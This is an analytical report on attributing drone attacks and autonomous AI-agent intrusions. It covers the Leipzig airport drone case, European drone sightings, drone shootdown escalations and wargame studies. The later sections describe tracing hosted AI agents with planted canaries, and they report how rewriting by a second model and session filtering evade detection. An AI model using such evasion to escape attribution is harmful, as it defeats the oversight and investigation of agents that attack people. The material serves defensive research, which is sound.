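A mobile link is less useful for finding a drone's pilot than an ordinary radio link, whose control station must be within range. A pilot using the phone network could have been in the next village or in another country. But police could still trace SIM cards to the shops that had sold them, and German media reported that a suspect's DNA was on the antenna. An autonomous drone would have needed neither a SIM card nor an antenna, so its makers could have left investigators without some of their best clues.

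The drone would still have needed people to bring explosives to Saxony and launch it. In November the police were looking for an unidentified person who had ridden an e-bike around the area between 31 July and 4 August, wearing a thick jacket and gloves in midsummer. By then they had also found a suspected launch site, according to *Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026) ("Search for a person after drone attack on Leipzig/Halle").

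### The case against Russia

On 1 September the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence together proved that Russia was responsible. According to Associated Press' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026), he said the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator were familiar from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine. He said intelligence also pointed to people who had acted on behalf of Russian state bodies, but did not say which ones. He thought that experts had planned the attack and left "low-level" agents to carry it out.

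Germany described the kinds of evidence it had but released little of it, so outsiders cannot check the comparison of components. Even a good match would not rule out someone using captured Russian parts to fake it.

The evidence about the suspects is harder to dismiss. One is a Belarusian who also holds a Russian passport and entered Europe's passport-free zone on an Italian tourist visa issued in Minsk, according to German media cited in AFP's *Two Russian suspects identified in Germany airport drone 'hybrid attack'* (2026). *Leipzig Sabotage*, a commentary by Emily Ferris of the British defence institute RUSI, describes the other as a man of Russian origin with a Latvian passport. Der Spiegel reported that one suspect might have links to Russian intelligence and to a 2024 arson attack on a hardware shop in Łódź, Poland. It also reported that a foreign intelligence service had told Germany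 in the first half of August that several people involved had links to Russian services. If these reports are right, the case against Russia is strong, but nearly all of the evidence reached the public through unnamed officials.

The agents' low rank would not absolve Russia of legal responsibility. If GRU officers recruited them and supplied the bomb, the officers' actions were acts of Russia under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The agents' own conduct would also be attributable to Russia if they were following Russian instructions.

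A German court had shown two weeks earlier how hard it can be to convict people at this level. Three Ukrainians had posted parcels containing GPS trackers towards Ukraine, and the court in Stuttgart found that a Russian state body was behind the shipments and wanted to scout routes for sabotage. It convicted one man, who had done it for pay, and acquitted the other two, who did not know who they were working for. The court could therefore attribute the operation to a state without convicting most of the people who carried it out. It is probably more common for a courier to go to prison without anyone being able to prove who gave the order.

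Russia denied the accusation. Its foreign intelligence service had already accused German politicians of blaming Moscow before the investigation was over. After the announcement, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the accusation a "far-fetched and contrived pretext" and said Germany had presented no convincing evidence. President Vladimir Putin said that the proof "has been planted" but did not say by whom. His claim is hard to believe, because a forger would have had to arrange suspects with the right travel history as well as a drone with the right parts. Zakharova's complaint about the lack of published evidence had more merit.

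Germany announced its response the same day. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026), Germany would close the Russian consulate in Bonn, end the lease on a Russian cultural centre in Berlin, propose more Russians for EU sanctions, tighten immigration controls and put more pressure on the "shadow fleet" of tankers that evade sanctions on Russian oil. Most of these steps would have been lawful even if Russia had done nothing, since a state may close a foreign consulate whenever it likes. Germany therefore did not need to meet the standard of proof for countermeasures, let alone for force. Patrick Heinemann, a German lawyer quoted by ComplexDiscovery, thought diplomatic measures and sanctions required only a sufficient probability that Russia was responsible.

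Semafor's *Berlin blames Russia for attempted drone attack* (2026) cites an editor at Die Zeit who said that the German government had never before openly accused Russia of an attempted attack inside Germany. When the government blamed Russia in 2024 for hacking a political party's email, it named the GRU and the hacking group, but it did not name an intelligence service or a suspect in the Leipzig case.

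### The 144 sightings

For most other reported drone flights over Europe, investigators had no wreckage, no DNA and often no proof that there was a drone. The most ambitious attempt to find a pattern in these reports is *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The researchers collected reports from the press and from ACLED, a database of conflict events, and removed cases they attributed to hobbyists or to spillover from the war in Ukraine. This left 144 incidents in 13 countries between August 2024 and February 2026. Germany had 58 and Belgium 25, and almost half of all the incidents were over military sites. The researchers also compared some of the incidents with ship-tracking data and satellite images, and interviewed European officials.

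They conclude that the Kremlin "highly likely" conducted a drone campaign and that ships linked to Russia "likely" launched some of the aircraft. They have only medium confidence that the Kremlin led the campaign, because rival intelligence services might have acted separately.

Their argument rests mainly on the pattern of the flights, which clustered around bases that reportedly store American nuclear weapons and places that support Ukraine. The flights usually happened at night, and witnesses often described drones larger than hobby models. At Kleine-Brogel air base in Belgium, small drones seemed to test the security services' radio frequencies before larger ones arrived, and the base's jammers then failed. The clearest sighting in Denmark was in January 2025, when police confirmed up to 20 large drones over the port of Køge, which NATO uses to send forces to the Baltic.

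Edwards and colleagues concede that some of the sightings were not Russian and some were not drones. Two Dutch outlets, Trouw and Dronewatch, examined 61 sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Denmark's military reviewed its own reports in June 2026 and concluded that they ranged from probable airliners to confirmed drones. The military had no record of normal drone activity to compare them with.

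Edwards and colleagues reply that Europe's radar is poor at detecting small, low-flying aircraft, so most real drones would also go unconfirmed. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the sightings, but it doesn't make them evidence. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that a high rate of false reports fits a Russian plan to create confusion. If confirmed and unconfirmed sightings both count as evidence of a campaign, it is hard to see what would count against it.

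The pattern also has other possible explanations. Military bases may report more drones because their guards watch the sky all night. Reports rose from about four a month to 22.5 a month between September and December 2025, when drones over Poland and the closure of Copenhagen airport were in the news. Part of that rise may have come from people looking up more often.

The evidence from ships needs a baseline too. When five drones appeared over a French nuclear submarine base at Île Longue, two of the suspicious ships were about 350 and 370 kilometres away, and the nearest tanker was just over 100 kilometres away. One estimate puts the shadow fleet at 1,300 tankers, and many pass through the North Sea and the Baltic. To show that the ships are connected to the drones, the researchers would have to count how many were equally close on nights when nobody saw a drone. They don't make this comparison,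 and they call the evidence circumstantial.

Russia seems likely to have flown some of these drones, but the dataset does not establish how many. Its summary says that no government had publicly attributed any of the 144 incidents to Russia, but its conclusion makes one exception. In February 2026 the Swedish military jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, which was visiting Malmö, and assessed that the drone had come from the Russian spy ship Zhigulevsk.

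### Reasons to stay silent

Weak evidence explains much of this silence. But governments may also hold back when they are fairly sure who was responsible.

One reason to withhold evidence is to protect sources. German security officials told the broadcaster ARD that they could not publish everything about Leipzig while the network behind it was still active. If a foreign service supplied some of the evidence, Germany would also have been unwise to reveal it without that service's consent. An outside investigative body would face the same difficulty with secret evidence.

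Allies also disagree about what should follow an accusation. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Prime Minister Donald Tusk promised to shoot down objects that violated Polish airspace, while NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said the alliance would not shoot down drones as a matter of policy. Later that year, Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chairman of NATO's military committee, suggested that pre-emptive action against the infrastructure behind Russian sabotage could sometimes count as defence. Italy publicly distanced itself from the remark. A government that accuses Russia before its allies agree on a response risks revealing their divisions to Moscow.

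An accusation also creates pressure to act on it. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, avoided suggesting that Russia was responsible in the first days after Leipzig, and the government eventually accused Russia and announced its measures at the same time. Many people still thought it had done too little, according to DW's *Russia's hybrid attacks on Germany* (2026). The foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said that Germany could react more strongly at any time but did not need to yet. That is easier to say after a failed attack than after one that destroys an aircraft.

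Doubt can therefore suit both sides, because Russia can deny an operation and the victim can avoid an unwanted confrontation without openly backing down. A better reason for caution is also that the first account may be wrong. Denmark's intelligence chief declined to name a culprit for the flights that closed Copenhagen airport in September 2025, though he compared them to hybrid attacks elsewhere in Europe. A Danish news site later reported that the police had told a key witness that she had not seen drones. If Denmark had formally accused Russia at the time, it might have had to withdraw the accusation.

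Edwards and colleagues think that European governments gradually come to treat violations of their airspace as routine when repeated flights go unanswered. On Schelling's account of thresholds, Russia may also take a government's silence for consent, even when the government is silent only because it does not know who was responsible.

### Whose drones entered Poland and the Baltic states

Attribution was much easier in Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, when up to 24 Russian drones crossed the border during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters took off, and Polish officials soon had wreckage to examine. Nobody seriously disputed that the drones were Russian, so the argument was about whether Russia had sent them there deliberately.

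Russia said it had planned no attacks on Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent some drones off course. Tusk rejected the idea that it was an accident, but President Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake. Edwards and colleagues note that several cheap Gerbera decoys were heading towards Rzeszów, the main airport for supplies to Ukraine, and that some of the recovered drones reportedly carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards.

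The SIM cards suggest that the sender expected the drones to fly within reach of those countries' phone networks, but a drone over western Ukraine could also pick up Polish signals near the border. The number of drones doesn't rule out an accident, because jamming could divert many of them at once. A deliberate probe still looks more likely, given the course towards Rzeszów.

Some of the damage was also difficult to attribute. Edwards and colleagues list damaged property in the village of Wyryki among the consequences of the incursion. A Polish minister later said that a missile from a Polish aircraft had apparently hit a house there.

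In March 2026, drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania over a few days while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. One flew in from Russia and struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Baltic officials concluded that the drones were Ukrainian, although Russia was the obvious suspect, and that Russian jamming had probably driven them off course.

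An automatic rule that treated any drone arriving from Russia as a Russian attack would have been wrong here. Knowing who launched the drones also did not fully settle who was to blame, because Ukraine had launched them but Russian jamming had probably sent them into Baltic airspace. Neither country seems to have meant to hit the power station, and Estonia supports Ukraine, so Estonia had little reason to treat the strike as an attack. The same strike by a Russian drone would have been much more dangerous, even if it was also an accident.

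### What NATO's articles did and did not do

A NATO member that suffers such an incident can invoke Article 4 of the alliance's founding treaty, under which the allies consult whenever one of them believes that its territory, independence or security is under threat. If the incident amounts to an armed attack, the member can invoke Article 5, under which the allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The article does not oblige any ally to go to war, because each takes "such action as it deems necessary", but a government that invoked it and received little help would be worse off than before.

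Poland requested consultations under Article 4 after the incursion of September 2025, the eighth time an ally had done so. Two days later NATO launched Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defences from the Baltic to the Black Sea. It mostly redeployed forces that members had already committed, and had no budget or command of its own. Estonia also requested consultations that month, after piloted Russian fighter jets had entered its airspace. Neither country invoked Article 5.

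After Leipzig, Wadephul said Germany was in close contact with its NATO and EU partners, but his list of measures included no request for consultations under Article 4. Rutte declared NATO's "full solidarity". Dobrindt said Germany was not at war, though it was a daily target of hybrid warfare. Heinemann argued that Article 5 did not apply because nothing had exploded and the damage was minimal, which put the incident below the threshold for an armed attack in the Nicaragua judgment.

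If Heinemann is right, the legal category of the attack may have depended on whether the detonator worked. Der Spiegel reported that investigators thought a successful explosion could have ignited the fuel in the aircraft's wing. The orders, agents and target would have been the same, but a burning cargo aircraft full of ammunition at a busy airport could have killed many people, and Germany would have found it much harder to limit its response to closing a consulate. A defender can easily apply a threshold based on damage after an attack, but such a threshold lets an attacker who is willing to gamble try again each time a bomb fails.

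Ferris argues that NATO does not know where its limits are and that Russia is expanding its activities to fill the gap. Romania's experience supports this. In September 2025 a Russian attack drone spent nearly 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Two F-16 pilots had legal authority to shoot it down but held back because debris might have hurt people on the ground. In May 2026 a drone crashed into a residential building in the city of Galați. According to osna.fm's *Wadephul Calls for Stronger NATO Air Defense Spending Amid Russian Drone Threats*, NATO said the drone had come from Russia, and Wadephul responded by urging the allies to spend more on air defence.

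## How states have reacted to incidents with uncrewed aircraft

European governments often did not know who had sent the drones over their bases. In three earlier incidents, each involving an aircraft operated by people on the ground, the targeted state knew within hours whose forces were responsible. Doubt about the culprit therefore cannot explain how it reacted, which makes these incidents a better test of the claim that limits weaken when no crew is at risk.

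### The Iranian drone over Israel, February 2018

On 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account. Israel quickly identified the drone's owner and its launch site, the T-4 air base near Palmyra, and soon sent eight jets to bomb the base. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, an F-16, on its way home. Both pilots ejected over northern Israel and survived. Israel then attacked 12 Syrian and Iranian targets, mostly near Damascus, and reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to Alnajar, who reviewed a recent book on drones.

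The Forge argues that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences, and that the exchange therefore began because the drone had no crew. This is plausible, but the fighting became much worse only after Israel sent pilots to punish the incursion. Israel could have stopped after shooting down the drone, but according to CSIS, it judged that the loss of one drone would not be enough to deter Iran from trying again.

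Israel also did not say publicly until April that the drone had carried explosives for an attack. It may have known this from the start and kept it secret, or it may have bombed T-4 when, as far as it knew, the drone could have been spying.

### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike, June 2019

Late on 19 June 2019 (GMT), an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Statement on the Shoot Down* (2019), issued the next day, named Iran's Revolutionary Guard and placed the launch near Goruk. The Guard openly acknowledged the attack. It said that the drone had violated Iranian airspace, as Dahlgren (2019) reported in *Iran Downs US Drone*, but the United States insisted that the drone had been over international waters.

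President Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian sites and then called them off. According to Fortune (2019), he said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He tweeted that he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand, but later told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, according to DW. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

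The day before he explained the cancellation, Trump told reporters that it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. He also said he found it hard to believe that the shootdown was intentional and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it, although the Guard had just announced that it had shot the drone down on purpose. Trump may have believed what he said, or he may have been giving Iran a way to avoid a confrontation. Either way, he could treat the attacker's intention as an open question even though the attacker's identity was certain.

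Iran reportedly said that it had chosen not to shoot down a US Navy P-8 aircraft that was flying near the drone with 35 people on board, according to WOAI (2019). If that is true, Iran picked the drone because it was empty. The Forge calls Iran's belief that the attack would provoke little response an error of judgement. It looks more like a gamble that succeeded, since Iran destroyed a very expensive aircraft and was not bombed in response. But one president's last-minute decision not to bomb Iran is weak evidence of a rule, and another president might have gone ahead.

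### The collision over the Black Sea, March 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and flew in front of it, and one hit its propeller. The Reaper's operators had to bring it down in the sea. The United States blamed Russia the same day and released video from the drone two days later. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone. American drones kept flying in the region, and the United States announced no military retaliation.

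General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that the harassment was clearly deliberate but that he did not yet know whether the collision was. The Americans could not tell even though the fighter had a human pilot, a human crew controlled the drone, and a camera recorded the approach. Autonomy would make it even harder to determine whether such a collision was deliberate.

According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian manoeuvres would have broken an agreement between the two countries on preventing incidents at sea if the American aircraft had been crewed. Jonathan Panter, an analyst cited by The Forge, thinks Russian commanders probably expected no severe response because no American lives were at risk, and no such response followed.

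### What military officers recommended

Israel bombed an air base after a drone entered its airspace, while the United States responded to the loss of one drone with only a cyberattack and to the loss of another with only protests. These cases differ in too many ways to show how much the absence of a crew mattered. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer, ran an experiment to isolate that effect.

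In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend how the United States should respond after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an allied state. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise the same.

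All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Of the teams that lost a crew, two wanted to hit military facilities, and the third planned to attack any Katunian forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies.

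Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven games are too few for statistical inference, though the split would be unlikely to arise by chance. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever Katunia shot down, the chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed condition was 1 in 35, since there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

A bigger problem is that the games changed both the type of aircraft and the number of deaths, since four people died in the crewed case. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. Some read that the pilot of a crewed aircraft had died, others that he had been captured or rescued. On average, officers wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

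Restraint had limits even in the wargames. Three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another drone. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses, especially from states with few drones, but the wargames didn't test this because each team faced only one shootdown. The officers were also planning for a commander, so they didn't have to worry about voters as a president would.

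Real events give less clear evidence than the games. Lin-Greenberg's opening example is Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the first incident and answered the second with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But Russia had said that none of its drones was missing, a denial that is far easier to make about a drone than about a pilot, so it could hardly retaliate for losing one. The death of a crew does not always lead to strikes either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and President Nixon sent a large fleet to the area but did not attack.

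The closest thing to an independent check is an earlier survey, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, ran it in 2016 and asked people whether they would respond to the loss of an aircraft in disputed territory by shooting down the rival's next military plane there. Among 259 members of the American public, 64 percent said they would if the lost aircraft was crewed, and 23 percent if it was a drone. A separate group of 656 people, many with military experience, answered similarly.

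Among 263 Indians, however, the gap was not statistically significant, and they were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that India's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may explain this. The samples are imperfect, since the two public groups came from an online marketplace for paid tasks. But the Indian result is a reason not to assume that two nuclear-armed neighbours would show the same restraint as the Americans.

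### Taking more risks, or adding a lower step

One reading of this evidence is that leaders take risks they would otherwise avoid when few lives are at stake. The Forge calls this moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who do not bear the consequences of their mistakes. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. The surveys support this. In the American public sample, 72 percent would approve of shooting down a rival's drone over disputed territory, compared with 45 percent for a crewed aircraft. According to Alnajar, officers in one of Lin-Greenberg's later surveys were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone as an equally threatening crewed Su-25.

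On the other reading, drones add what CSIS calls a "new rung" to the escalation ladder. A state can destroy a drone to show that it is serious, and the owner can respond without killing anyone. Schelling thought that simple, all-or-nothing limits were the ones that lasted, and not killing anyone is such a limit. Both sides seem to have kept to it in June 2019, if Iran did spare the P-8. On this view, attacking a rival's aircraft has become more acceptable, but killing the rival's people would still change the nature of the conflict.

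Lin-Greenberg is the main defender of the second reading, but he largely accepts the first. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate, and he writes, in a passage quoted by Schleusener, that lower risks create "a moral hazard". The two sides disagree mainly about the total amount of violence, and Alnajar criticizes the book for never reaching a verdict on that total.

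Drones could increase the total number of serious escalations even if each shootdown became less likely to cause one. If the American survey is accurate, people are 23/64, or about 36 percent, as willing to escalate over a drone as over a crewed aircraft. Drones would then reduce the number of escalations only if they led to fewer than 2.8 times as many shootdowns. If officers shot down drones five times as often as crewed aircraft, there would be about 1.8 times as many escalations. This is a rough estimate, not a forecast, because the figures come from different groups answering hypothetical questions.

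Drones can also remove some of the steps short of firing. A fighter can frighten the pilot of a crewed aircraft by flying close to it, but a drone's distant operator may not feel threatened or even see the fighter. CSIS found that a commander facing an approaching drone may therefore have few options between ignoring it and firing. The former officials and operators it consulted mostly thought that naval commanders would be quicker to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft, though many of them had first said they would treat the two alike, as American policy implies. A rival is unlikely to know the American threshold for firing if experienced Americans are themselves unsure of it.

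The lower-step argument seems strongest in the case the experiments tested, where a state loses a surveillance drone. It applies much less to a state that a drone has attacked. Players in the wargames stayed calm because the aircraft they lost had no crew. If a drone kills people on the ground, their government has no such reason for calm. Israel's response in 2018 fits this distinction, at least if Israel already believed that the drone was armed.

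### Machines that make their own decisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns remotely operated aircraft, and the most relevant experiment on autonomy suggests the opposite. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only humans operated it.

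This makes it harder for a government to excuse an attack as a malfunction. Even if the excuse is true and the victim believes it, the victim might hold the owner more responsible for having trusted a machine. The survey also told the experts that they were judging an accident, whereas a real government would first have to decide whether to believe that.

People seem to respond differently when their own side uses AI. The same experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University put military and policy professionals through simulated crises with no AI, with AI as an aid, or with AI authorised to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, the participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. That hesitation could restrain a government in a crisis,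 provided that the AI doesn't act in the meantime.

The experiments in *Algorithmic Aversion?* and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* measure whether people approve of using autonomous weapons, but not how they would react to being attacked by one. The literature lacks a version of Lin-Greenberg's wargame in which an uncrewed aircraft kills people and some teams learn that an operator chose the target while others learn that software did.

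### Iran Air Flight 655

The destruction of Flight 655 in 1988 is the best-known case of a deadly mistake involving an automated combat system, although people decided to fire. The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards it. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, according to the US Navy's inquiry, but crew members told the captain it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. He fired about seven minutes after take-off.

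Iran knew the same day that the United States had shot down the airliner. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America, according to The Forge. The American explanation, that the crew of the Vincennes had mistaken the Airbus for a much smaller fighter, was probably harder to accept because the ship was one of the most advanced warships in the world. American officials further hurt their credibility by first announcing that the ship had shot down an F-14, and by not publicly admitting until 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters at the time.

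The Forge treats the case as an example of escalation, but the war did not escalate. Two weeks later Iran accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, after eight years of fighting. Historians disagree about how much the loss of the airliner influenced that decision, since Iran was already losing ground and short of money. But some Iranian leaders seem to have concluded that the United States was now openly joining the war on Iraq's side and would use any means to defeat them. If so, they mistook an accident for a deliberate threat and gave way because they were too weak to fight, whereas a stronger country might have fought back.

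## Proposals for tracing agents and for independent investigators

Most proposals for better attribution deal with who sent an attack, which is easier to establish than why. Iran knew in 1988 who had shot down Flight 655, but some of its leaders misunderstood why. Some proposals would give investigators new technical methods, and others would create an independent body to judge the evidence. The technical proposals address a problem seen in the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim and the model provider each held half the evidence and neither knew it.

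### Planting a signal for the provider to find

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two halves. An agent that uses a hosted model sends much of what it reads to the model provider, which records it under a customer's account. If investigators can get the agent to read something distinctive, the provider can search its records for it. Chocron and colleagues call this planted signal a canary, and their protocol has four steps:

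1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, works out what the agent is likely to read and puts a canary there.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read it, and sends the canary and a short time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A provider that finds matches ranks them for review. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the account details to investigators through a legal process.

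Planting a canary is easy if the agent answers messages, as a scam chatbot does. If the agent seeks out its own victims, investigators have to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there. A wrong guess gains them nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone either.

The operator doesn't have to cooperate with the search or even know about it. But markings on drones would require the owners' cooperation, and so, probably, would cryptographic identities for agents, which *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) lists among emerging proposals.

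### Exact strings and signals carried by meaning

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a customer-support message. When the operator did not filter what the agent read, the provider's search recovered every code that Chocron and colleagues had put into a conversation or a practice website's responses. Ordinary processing can still lose a string, for example when speech recognition transcribes it wrongly or a summary leaves it out.

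A hostile operator can go further and rewrite everything before the model sees it, which destroys canaries that rely on exact strings. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. These tend to survive rewording, and an operator who removes them may also remove information the agent needs.

Many callers are angry, so a single feature like anger identifies nobody. The investigator instead picks a secret set of features from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of the set. In one test, the list had 30 features and the set had five, which allows 142,506 different sets. A match required at least three of the five. An attacker who knew the list but not the set, and always removed the same 15 features, would escape half the time. To be sure of escaping, the attacker would have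 to remove 28.

### Detection, false matches and evasion

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated conversations, on web pages, and on an agent that tried to break into 15 practice websites. These are the results with five planted features:

| Setting | Detected, no evasion | Detected after general rewording | Detected after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
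| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the attacker knows the full list of features and rewrites every one it finds. In conversations with five planted features, this nearly defeated the search. With nine, detection was still 85 percent, and the rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. In a hacking test with six planted features, the rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent.

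These drawbacks for the attacker may not last. In the hacking tests, a second copy of the agent's own model, the small Qwen 3.5-9B, did the rewriting. A stronger model could probably hide the features with less damage.

An attacker who also knows how many features the provider needs for a match can discard any session that contains that many of the listed features. In the settings that Chocron and colleagues tested, this would mean discarding 84 percent of ordinary conversations, or 43 percent of ordinary hacking sessions. A scammer could hardly work this way, but a spy with plenty of time and many possible targets might.

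False matches are a more serious problem than the table suggests. If 10,000 similar sessions were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 3.6 percent would flag about 360 innocent sessions along with the guilty one. Investigators could plant a second set and keep only the sessions that matched both times. That would leave about 13 innocent sessions if the errors were independent, but a session that contained many common features once would probably contain them again. A match on meaning is therefore a lead to follow up, and a government should not accuse anyone based on it.

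The rates are also uncertain. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

### Agents that run on the attacker's own computers

If the operator runs the model on its own computers, no provider has records to search. Chocron and colleagues' protocol does not cover such agents. They argue that even sophisticated attackers rely on hosted models because those are the most capable, and they cite the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. This argument is good for criminals but weaker for a military cyber command, which can afford its own computers and has strong reason to keep its plans off a foreign company's servers.

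The protocol also depends on the provider's honesty. A Chinese company is unlikely to search its records for American investigators who suspect the Chinese army, and an American company might be just as unhelpful in the reverse case. The method is therefore least effective for tracing attacks by states, which are the most important attacks for thresholds.

It might have worked well at Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to hide the agents, so an exact string in a file the agents read could have been enough to trace them. But Hugging Face would have had to include OpenAI among the companies it asked, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

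Even a correct match shows only that an account's model processed the planted text. Someone may have stolen the account owner's access key. If the attack victim's staff gave the text to a commercial model while investigating, their session could match too.

### What the agent's own machine can show

Investigators who seize the computer that ran an agent can learn much more. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's machine and can send emails, run commands and browse the web. They copied the disk after each of a series of actions and compared the copies to find the traces each action left.

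OpenClaw keeps most of its data in one hidden folder. Its transcripts record the user's messages, each tool the agent called and what the tool returned. Messages sent through Telegram can include the sender's username and account number. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators can still read it. A separate log covers some of the same events, and an action that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests someone has edited the transcript. Investigators would have to get to the log quickly, because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours.

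These records are directly relevant to whether a person chose the target. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action by whether the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from a vague instruction, or the agent started it alone, with a fourth group for actions that nobody can classify. An investigator could easily misclassify an action, because when an OpenClaw agent delegates a task to a second agent, the second agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a "user", although no person wrote them.

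Intent is harder to recover. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out what shaped the decision. OpenClaw also does not save the model's full input at the time it acted. Investigators cannot recover this information by running the agent again, because the same request can lead to different actions. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, a request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed a file of recurring duties.

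The study covered one program on one operating system, and Gruber and Hilgert did not examine the computer's memory or network traffic. A careful attacker could also wipe the disk. But the records are on the operator's machine, so they could help even when the model ran there too. Police might use a canary to find an account, then use the account to find the machine, but they could not do this if the machine was in a rival's military headquarters.

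### An attribution body without governments

Even good evidence has to persuade people who distrust whoever collected it. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a report by the American research organisation RAND Corporation, proposed a permanent Global Cyber Attribution Consortium to investigate major attacks and publish its findings. Microsoft, which had made a similar proposal, paid for the study.

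The consortium would have 20 to 40 members from technology companies, universities and research organisations. A victim would ask for an investigation and open its networks to a small team. Other members would look for faults in the team's conclusions, and the accused could respond before publication. The consortium would state how confident it was and publish dissenting opinions, but would not recommend punishment.

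Governments could volunteer information to the consortium but could not be members. Davis and colleagues feared that governments would rely on evidence they refused to publish, shape findings to suit their interests, and steer the consortium away from their own operations. The Internet Governance Project's *A Global Cyber-Attribution Organization* (2017) also favoured a body independent of states. Microsoft's plan and an earlier one from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, would have included governments. The body proposed by the Atlantic Council would also have had a role in enforcement.

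Davis and colleagues accept that a consortium without governments would have to say it could not reach a confident finding in cases that need secret intelligence. Germany's case over the Leipzig drone rested partly on intelligence, so it might have ended that way. The consortium would be most useful when the public evidence was already good.

Excluding governments also does not remove their influence. Davis and colleagues suggested Kaspersky, Huawei and Microsoft as possible members of the consortium. A few months later, the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software because of the company's alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Huawei seems unlikely to sign a finding against China's Ministry of State Security, and few Americans would probably trust the consortium if Huawei persuaded it to clear the ministry.

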